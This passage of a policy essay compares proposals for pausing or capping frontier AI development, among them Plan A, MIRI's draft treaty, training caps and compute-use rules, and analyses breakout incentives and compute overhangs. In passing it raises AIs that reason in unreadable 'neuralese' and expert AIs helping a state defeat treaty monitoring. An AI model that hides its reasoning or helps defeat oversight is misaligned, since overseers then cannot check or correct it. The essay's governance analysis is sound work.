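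#### The payoffs

Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is equally hypothetical. Other reasonable values give very different dates. The simulation implies a catastrophe risk of 80% if both countries race, twice the figure in the payoff table. At that risk, the leader would rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation can hold until month 10.4. If AI is much safer at the start, with a 25% risk at full speed, a joint pause is worth less and cooperation fails almost immediately.

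We can therefore infer little about a real agreement from the precise month. The more reliable result is that the time to respond shrinks while compute grows, whatever the payoffs.

#### Compute growth

That result requires compute to grow throughout the pause. If both countries stopped adding chips on the first day, the window would stay at 12 months and the agreement would not run out of time. If compute grew at the recent rate of 2.6 times a year, the agreement would last about seven months longer than in the main example. Countries would be less tempted to break an agreement that also limited chip production than one that only capped training runs, which would let the stock of chips keep growing.

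#### What a short lead is worth

The follower doesn't stay ahead in the simulation, although Gan treats passing the leader's paused model as a decisive success. Even if the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader completes the takeoff first, in month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed.

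If only the finish matters, this follower has no reason to break out. A temporary lead is decisive only if the follower can use it before the leader recovers, perhaps to gain a military advantage. Such a lead might last for years here, so assuming it would be decisive isn't absurd, but the argument depends heavily on that assumption.

The assumption matters less between equals, because neither country has a stronger research programme to fall back on. Cooperation between equals can hold until month 12.4 if a breakout must gain 12 months of full-speed progress to be decisive, but it can't start if six months are enough.

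According to Forethought, Plan A would reduce the United States' share of the world's compute from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. The United States would go from having ten times as much compute as China to less than twice as much. In Gan's model, that change alone would make the agreement harder to maintain.

### More parties that could resume

The game has two players, but a long pause would probably involve more. While the leaders pause, other countries and companies can buy chips and learn the published methods. Under Plan A, Davidson expects the number of projects capable of a dangerously fast intelligence explosion to keep rising during the 2030s.

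The plan's designers intend some of this. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says that several companies in several countries would reach the level of the pause, which would prevent a few people from controlling all advanced AI. This would also enable more parties to end the pause.

If each capable party has a 2% chance of breaking out of the pause in any year, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one breakout in five years is about 18% with two parties and about 64% with ten. Real decisions wouldn't be independent, since one breakout could set off others and a strong joint threat could deter several parties at once.

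More parties also make it more likely that one of them is unusually optimistic about safety. A government that considers catastrophe much less likely than the others do has more reason to break the pause, and a pause only works if all the capable parties hold back.

The spread may be easier to control than these examples suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that all the important chip companies and factories are in the United States, China or countries that depend closely on one of them. Most chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If the American and Chinese governments agreed, they could decide who gets new chips.

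Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks this underestimates other countries and companies. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, the European Union, cloud providers and equipment makers all have their own interests, and they would bargain over exemptions, access to technology and security guarantees. This seems right for a pause of many years. The two largest powers could probably stop most countries from building a frontier cluster quickly, but they need some of those countries to make the chips.

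### Companies and changes of government

Gan also treats each country as a single decision-maker with fixed preferences. In practice, companies that stand to profit from a restart would press their government to allow one, and the pressure would grow with the backlog. A developer that could train a much better model within months loses more by waiting than it did when the pause began. So do investors who paid for data centres in the hope of an early restart.

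Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips. Chip makers might tolerate a pause in training if inference sales kept growing, but they would probably fight one that limited chip production. The pause that best limits the backlog's growth may therefore attract the most opposition.

Publishing research could weaken the profit motive. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of Plan A's co-authors, argues that companies gain less from a better method if competitors can copy it straight away. The post accepts that some pressure would remain, because many researchers want to make progress for its own sake and better AI would enlarge the whole industry. But publication also makes a secret breakout more effective, because anyone who breaks the pause has more methods to use.

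A five-year pause would also have to survive at least one American presidential election, and a new president might doubt the danger or want credit for the economic growth that a restart would bring. If the pause worked, voters would have seen years without a catastrophe, and some would conclude there had never been much to fear.

*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The majority included supporters of both main parties, so a change of the party in power needn't end a pause. But people who think AI is moving too fast in 2026 may not support a complete halt, and those who do may not still support it after several years.

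*Five counterintuitive insights from plan a* cites another Plan A author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, or about 7% a year if the risk is the same every year. The post's writer puts the chance that a secret project overtakes the deal at about 20%. These are personal judgements, but they come from people who favour the deal, and they suggest that open political collapse is a bigger danger than cheating.

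### Why a pause could become more stable

The temptation to break out depends on governments' beliefs about the danger as well as on the number of chips. In Gan's example, a country that breaks out alone accepts a 20% risk of catastrophe. If both governments put that risk at 34% instead, a breakout would be worth no more than a joint pause:

0.66 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 2.5

Neither country would then want to break out, even without monitoring. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on people. At a risk of 50%, breaking out would be worth only 1.7. He argues that AI should give rivals more reason to hold back than nuclear weapons do, because nuclear weapons are far less dangerous to the country that owns them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, similarly conclude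 that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the risk of catastrophe, because a country then loses more by leaving.

The backlog could add to this fear. If the takeoff after a long pause would be much faster and harder to control, a government might see a breakout in year five as more dangerous to itself than one in year one. Gan's model leaves this out because it keeps the risks constant.

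But fear helps only if it applies to the breakout itself and all the capable parties share it. If a government thinks its own secret programme would be fairly safe and only an open race would be disastrous, it may expect its rival to be too frightened to restart. This is why the threat is not credible in the version with an 80% risk. Successful safety research creates a similar difficulty, because it makes a joint pause safer but may also persuade some governments that they can restart safely.

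Monitoring can also improve with experience. In the example, deterrence in month 24 costs 1.80 and each country will pay at most 1.5. A 17% fall in the cost of monitoring over two years would close that gap, which seems possible for a new inspection system starting from almost nothing. The AI 2040 scenario, which describes Plan A as a story, imagines much larger improvements. *plan a by ai 2040* quotes the scenario's description of its international agreements as "more stable than ever" by the time human lie detection works well. The same review notes that AI would help little with enforcement at the start of the deal, when the two sides would know least about each other.

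Shih, Song and colleagues argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that verification could give both countries more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments, and so allow wider cooperation. Confidence gained during a pause can offset part of the growing temptation to break it. In the trust calculation above, a follower that became 90% sure of the leader during the first year would still comply in month 12, whereas one that stayed at 60% would not.

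Kokotajlo compares the contact he hopes for to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials planned together constantly instead of just signing one treaty. The Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb project at the time, so the alliance didn't depend on full trust. It broke down soon after the two countries defeated their common enemy. A shared fear of AI might last longer, since the danger would remain as long as anyone could restart AI development.

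Regular renewals would give countries another reason to comply. Gan models only a single round of decisions, but if the agreement were renewed repeatedly, a country that broke out would also lose the benefits of future cooperation, which could be worth more than a brief lead. This incentive is strongest when governments expect to keep renewing the agreement, and it weakens if one of them expects to lose power soon.

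Shared concern about AI has so far led to talks but not a pause. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, describe the most concrete result, an apparent agreement to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time, and note that companies in both countries don't yet provide the information that even this channel would need.

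## Pauses and caps designed to limit catch-up

A pause gets harder to keep as unused chips and methods build up, so some proposals try to limit the build-up. Others allow it but control how fast developers may use those chips and methods when they restart.

### Limits on chips

Halting chip production is the most direct way to keep the stock of chips from growing. After a three-year halt, at least half of the original computing power would still work, but no developer could restart with a much larger stock than the world had before. Engineers could keep improving chip designs during the halt, so the first chips made afterward might be much better than the last ones made before it.

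*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at MIRI, proposes a less drastic measure, a draft agreement led by the United States and China. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, power use, intelligence work and inspections. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. At 30% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take more than three years to complete the largest training run the agreement allows.

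The main text provides for tracking new chips but does not limit how many chips factories make, so the stock of chips could keep growing as long as customers paid for inference. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could abandon the agreement and quickly build superintelligence. If governments decommissioned the chips and factories instead, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The researchers chose the more permissive version to let people keep using existing AI, and they rely on inspections and enforcement to prevent a breakout.

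A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A wanted governments to destroy many of the chips, the factories and the machines that print the finest circuits, and to break up the teams that know how to use them. The participant guessed that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years. A Plan A author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs would matter much more if nobody else had many. Over a decade, the project might make its algorithms 10 or 100 times as efficient.

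The participant answered that most GPUs break after about five years, but the record of the Titan supercomputer doesn't support that claim. A better argument was that a secret project would also need robots and factories to turn a smarter AI into military power, and that other governments would probably notice and bomb them.

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of chips. If the stock were the 42 million H100 equivalents expected at the start of 2027, the missing 1.5% would be 630,000, about six times the number needed to train Grok 4 over three months. Halting chip production limits the overhang but makes hidden chips more important, because they would remain 1.5% of the total rather than falling to about 0.015% as the legal stock grew a hundredfold.

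### Training caps, fixed and falling

Governments could also leave chips alone and limit training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is titled, was an early draft that borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues set two thresholds:

- Developers may not train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
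- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, they need approval and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10^22, they need no permission.

Grok 4 used about 500 times the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations, would also have been illegal to train, though people could keep using it.

A fixed cap gets looser every year because developers learn to do more with the same computation. If efficiency improves by a factor *a* each year, a run at the cap is worth *a*^t times as much after t years. To hold capability still, regulators would have to lower the cap to

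cap after t years = original cap / a^t

The table applies this to a cap of 10^24, starting from the methods of 2025. The first row is the usual estimate of 3 at half speed.

| Efficiency gain per year | Years until a run at a fixed cap matches Grok 4 | Cap that would hold capability still after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 11.3 | 6.4 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 4.1 × 10^21 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 1.3 × 10^20 |
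| 10 | 2.7 | 10^19 |

A single H100 can do about 4.7 × 10^21 operations in three months. With a threefold yearly gain, a falling cap would therefore within five years restrict what one chip could do. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

The cap might hold longer than the table suggests. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most algorithmic gains grow with scale, small training runs benefit less from new methods than large ones do.

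A falling cap also leaves a larger overhang than a fixed one, because unused methods build up along with chips. Under a fixed cap, developers use better methods as they find them, so mainly chips build up. If algorithms improve threefold each year, lifting a falling cap after two years would release a ninefold improvement in algorithms on top of the extra chips.

Regulators could avoid a sudden jump by raising the cap in steps. If they started at 10^24 FLOP and allowed runs to grow fivefold a year, as frontier runs did before the cap, developers would need almost four years to return to the size of Grok 4's training run. Companies would have a strong reason to lobby for larger steps, though.

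Scher and colleagues give no end date for the restrictions. They suggest possible conditions for lifting them, including years of successful alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They also suggest that a globally monitored project develop AI from then on. Such a project would start with the overhang, but its supervisors could decide how fast to use it.

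### Restricting research or publishing it

To keep better algorithms from weakening the cap, Scher and colleagues would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They worry about sudden advances as well as slow, steady gains. By an estimate they cite, the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress, and another such advance could come with little warning. Someone might also find an approach that needs far less computation than today's methods.

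They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of illegal research. If this worked, few new methods would build up and some researchers would lose their skills, but chips would still accumulate.

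The AI Futures Project prefers nearly the opposite rule. Plan A would make publication compulsory, which is meant to give companies less reason to look for better algorithms.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement found weaknesses in both approaches. One argued that breakthroughs such as the transformer spread because companies gave them away, so the law should punish people who pass on advanced methods. An author of Plan A replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Secrecy is also a problem between governments, because if American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm and each could use it in secret.

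Publication still leaves first movers an advantage, because a company can profit from a method before its rivals copy it. According to one commenter, a Plan A author conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Another reader doubted that regulators could do more than halve the speed of algorithmic progress. The reader imagined an Indian company publishing too little about a new technique, and American and European companies copying it before regulators could agree on a response.

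Compulsory publication keeps any one developer from building a private stock of methods during a pause. It doesn't reduce the total stock, and all developers could start using those methods on the same day.

### Rules for how companies use their compute

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published four options for slowing American developers by restricting what companies do with their chips, without limiting the number of chips.

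The simplest option is to require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Inspectors would only have to confirm that no chips were training or improving models. Companies would keep earning revenue and accumulating chips, along with any training data they had prepared in advance. The group sees this as a stopgap until regulators are ready to allow some training again.

Another option would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving up to 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of its code, so auditors wouldn't need to decide whether each experiment was really about safety. Companies couldn't buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data, because they could then use compute counted as serving customers to prepare their next model. The group suggests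 starting with a safety minimum of about 5%, so that companies would do little harm even if they spent all of it on capabilities.

Gan estimates that minimums of this kind would stretch the takeoff from 18 months to 30. That figure assumes companies spend 7.7% of compute on capability research, a share Gan chose because it produces a delay of exactly one year. Other shares follow from the same equations:

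new date = (1/γ) × ln[1 + M × (e^(γ × old date) − 1)]

Here γ is the monthly growth rate of research speed, about 0.058, and M is the square root of the ratio of the old research share to the new one. If the new share is 5%, M is about 3.2 and the takeoff lasts 33 months. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which raises the effective share to 10% and shortens the takeoff to 28 months.

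These minimums leave an overhang inside each company. If the government abolished them, a company could raise the share of its compute used for research from 10% to 50% as soon as it moved its customers to other chips or turned them away. In Gan's model, five times the research compute makes research about 2.2 times as fast.

A different rule would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow research most near the end of the takeoff, when each new model would otherwise speed up research the most. Auditors would have to inspect how a company used AI and decide which uses counted as AI research. Nine months may also be too short, since in Gan's scenario a 21-month lag is needed to delay any milestone by a full year. The backlog would consist of finished models, which could start doing research the day the rule ended.

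The most ambitious option is a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk. The safer a company's systems were, the faster it would be allowed to move. Unlike the other three, this rule would directly limit a dangerous burst of progress, because a company with a large backlog would have to satisfy the assessors before using it.

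The ceiling can't guarantee a particular delay. Gan set it to cause a 12-month delay if safety research is as productive as expected. The delay would be 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. Companies would also press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

### Restarting on the old schedule

In Gan's model, a lab that pauses for the first 12 months of a takeoff finishes only 5.2 months late, because it has four times as much compute when it restarts. Gan's replay rule removes this advantage. It allows the lab the same amount of research compute at each stage that it would have had without the pause:

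new research share = old research share / growth in compute during the pause

If the lab used half its compute for research before a one-year pause and its compute quadruples during the pause, the new share is one eighth, because one eighth of four units equals half of one unit. From then on, the lab's research compute grows at its old rate, and every milestone comes exactly a year late.

| Length of pause | Share if compute grows 4 times a year | Share if it grows 2.6 times a year |
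|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 31% |
| 1 year | 12.5% | 19% |
| 2 years | 3.1% | 7.4% |
| 3 years | 0.8% | 2.8% |

The lab can use the spare compute for safety research or for customers. In the version with the most safety research, customers get nothing until the takeoff ends in month 30, and they lose 13% of the value of five years of service. In another version, the lab pauses for 7.5 months, then gives 21% of compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. This reduces the loss to 4.1%, but safety research must be more productive for the lab to stay under the risk ceiling.

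The rule has to stay in force until the milestone that governments want to delay. Suppose a lab pauses for a year, follows the rule for six months after restarting, and then returns to using half its compute for research. By Gan's equations, it finishes the takeoff seven months late instead of 12. If it follows the rule for a year, the delay is 9.3 months.

It also corrects only for improvements in chips. If researchers elsewhere made training three times as efficient during the pause, the lab could do more with one eighth of its compute than it could with half before. A regulator that wanted to remove this gain too would have to cut the share to about 4%, and would need a reliable measure of algorithmic progress to justify the cut.

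### Plan A

Plan A allows a very large stock of chips but is designed to control everything done with them. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones to data centres that both sides can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

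Summaries of the scenario seem to disagree about its dates because they describe different parts of it. The AI Futures Project says superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Forethought's critique has software progress pausing from about 2030, while Astral Codex Ten places a pause in the mid-2030s. The two pauses are separate:

| Period | Limit on capability | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
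| Late 2020s to 2030 | The deal begins with a temporary halt to new training | About to grow fivefold a year |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a shared ceiling at the same rate | About 100 times the 2030 level by 2033 |
| Mid-2030s | AI stays at the level of top human experts | Growth slows to 1.3–2 times a year from 2034 |
| Around 2040 | People hand some control to trusted AIs, and superintelligence follows | About 10,000 times the 2030 level |

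Astral Codex Ten also describes roughly ten years of work with AIs at the top human level, but the dates leave only about five.

Under Plan A, capability rises during the 2030s mostly because developers have more chips, while regulators hold back better algorithms. Plan A calls for the extra compute partly for safety. Billions of AIs could work on alignment, and large models can reason in words that people can read. Faster software progress might instead lead to "neuralese", in which a model reasons in strings of numbers that nobody can follow. The plan is meant to end when people trust AI enough to let it enforce the peace, not with a restart of the race. If the deal collapsed earlier, however, the chips would still exist.

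### Mutual compute destruction

To deter a breakout, Plan A makes each country's computers easy for the other to destroy. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and American chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada, under the same arrangement with the United States. If one country broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy that country's data centres.

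Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a related form of deterrence, in which rivals sabotage any state's attempt to dominate through AI. Under Plan A, countries would go further and deliberately place their computers where a rival could attack them.

In Forethought's critique, Davidson doubts that the threat would work, for three reasons. First, the extra chips could shorten a year-long intelligence explosion to a couple of weeks or even a day, so inspectors who took several days to notice might be too late. Second, the country could copy its new models and algorithms to a safe place before it lost its data centres. Third, millions of expert AIs might help it defeat the monitoring, so Davidson wants AIs everywhere to have safeguards against giving such help. A reader commenting on Forethought's post objected that some experiments take a week to give a result, regardless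 of compute. That would give inspectors more time, but still not much if the explosion lasted two weeks.

Davidson also doubts whether the other side could destroy the computers fast enough, because a country planning a breakout could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism and send troops to defend its data centres. He suggests keeping each country's forces well away from its own data centres. A third power would complicate this. If Europe caught up, it might have some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Neither country could then destroy all of them alone, and the United States would have to trust China to do its part.

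Davidson worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat at all. In nuclear deterrence, a country doesn't attack because it expects retaliation. Under Plan A, the same fear could protect a country that breaks the deal, since China might hesitate to destroy American data centres if it expected to lose its own. The destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, or the offender could soon rebuild. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview summary, describes a future in which the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. A government that carried out the threat in those conditions would be choosing to destroy most of what supports its people.

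China would have a further reason to hesitate. Both countries would keep some chips in protected storage, in proportion to what they owned before the deal. In 2040, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much after mutual destruction. The United States would regain its old advantage, which makes its threat more credible. China might also fear that an American government would invent a violation as an excuse to carry it out.

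Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This would deal with hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

The AI Futures Project knew about the problem before it published the scenario, since Davidson had raised it when he read a draft. Its main answer is the threat of mutual destruction. In its August 2026 proposals, it repeated that unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff once an international agreement ended. It considered such a threat less important for a purely American slowdown, which would last about a year at most. These replies explain why Plan A needs the threat, but they don't show that a president would carry it out within days.

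### Software first

Davidson's alternative is to ban new AI chips and factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. Under this plan, a country that broke the deal would have few unused chips. In the discussion of Plan A, a participant proposed a similar policy and guessed that restricting compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

Davidson acknowledges two serious drawbacks. Developers might have to adopt neuralese earlier, when they would have less capable AIs to help make it safe. Algorithms are also easier to steal than chips, so secret projects could benefit from legal research. Better security would help, and so would algorithms that work only at very large scale or on the particular chips that legal projects use.

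Davidson still leans towards starting with software, because that choice is easier to reverse. If the software turned out to be unsafe, governments could build more chips, though this would take time. But if Plan A's monitoring turned out to be unreliable, governments would have to destroy data centres and factories that people depended on. Davidson isn't sure which plan is safer, and his impression is that the AI Futures Project isn't sure either.

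The argument about reversibility is strong for a ten-year pause, during which compute under Plan A would grow 10,000-fold. It is weaker for a two-year pause, during which chips at the recent growth rate would contribute about a factor of 7 and algorithms about a factor of 9. A software-first plan avoids an overhang only if developers may use new methods about as fast as researchers find them. If regulators hold back new methods, unused methods accumulate instead of chips.

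### The designs compared

The table assumes that each design works as intended until it ends.

| Design | Overhang left at the end | What inspectors must verify | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to chip production | New methods and chip designs | Factories and hidden chips | Less compute for customers |
| Dismantling the chip industry | Mostly methods | Factories, toolmakers and secret projects | A decade or more to rebuild |
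| Fixed training cap | Chips | Large training runs | Fewer gains from scale |
| Falling training cap | Chips and methods | Smaller runs every year | Increasingly intrusive inspections |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Chips, but few new methods | Chips, training runs and researchers' work | Bans on some research |
| Compulsory publication | Chips and methods open to all | That companies publish everything | Lost trade secrets |
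| All compute to inference | Chips and stored training data | That no chips train models | No new models |
| 70% inference, 25% safety | Chips that can switch to research | Division of compute | Slower improvement |
| Only older models for AI research | Newer models ready to do research | How companies use AI internally | Slower research |
| Risk ceiling | Chips and methods too risky to use yet | The risk itself | Unpredictable delay |
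| Replay rule | Spare compute, if the rule ends early | Research compute at each stage | 4–13% of five years' services in Gan's scenario |
| Plan A | Up to 10,000 times the compute, plus banned methods | Nearly all chips and research, within days | Most of the economy at risk of destruction |
| Software first | Methods that regulators hold back | Factories, hidden chips and leaks | Less compute, and possibly less readable AI |
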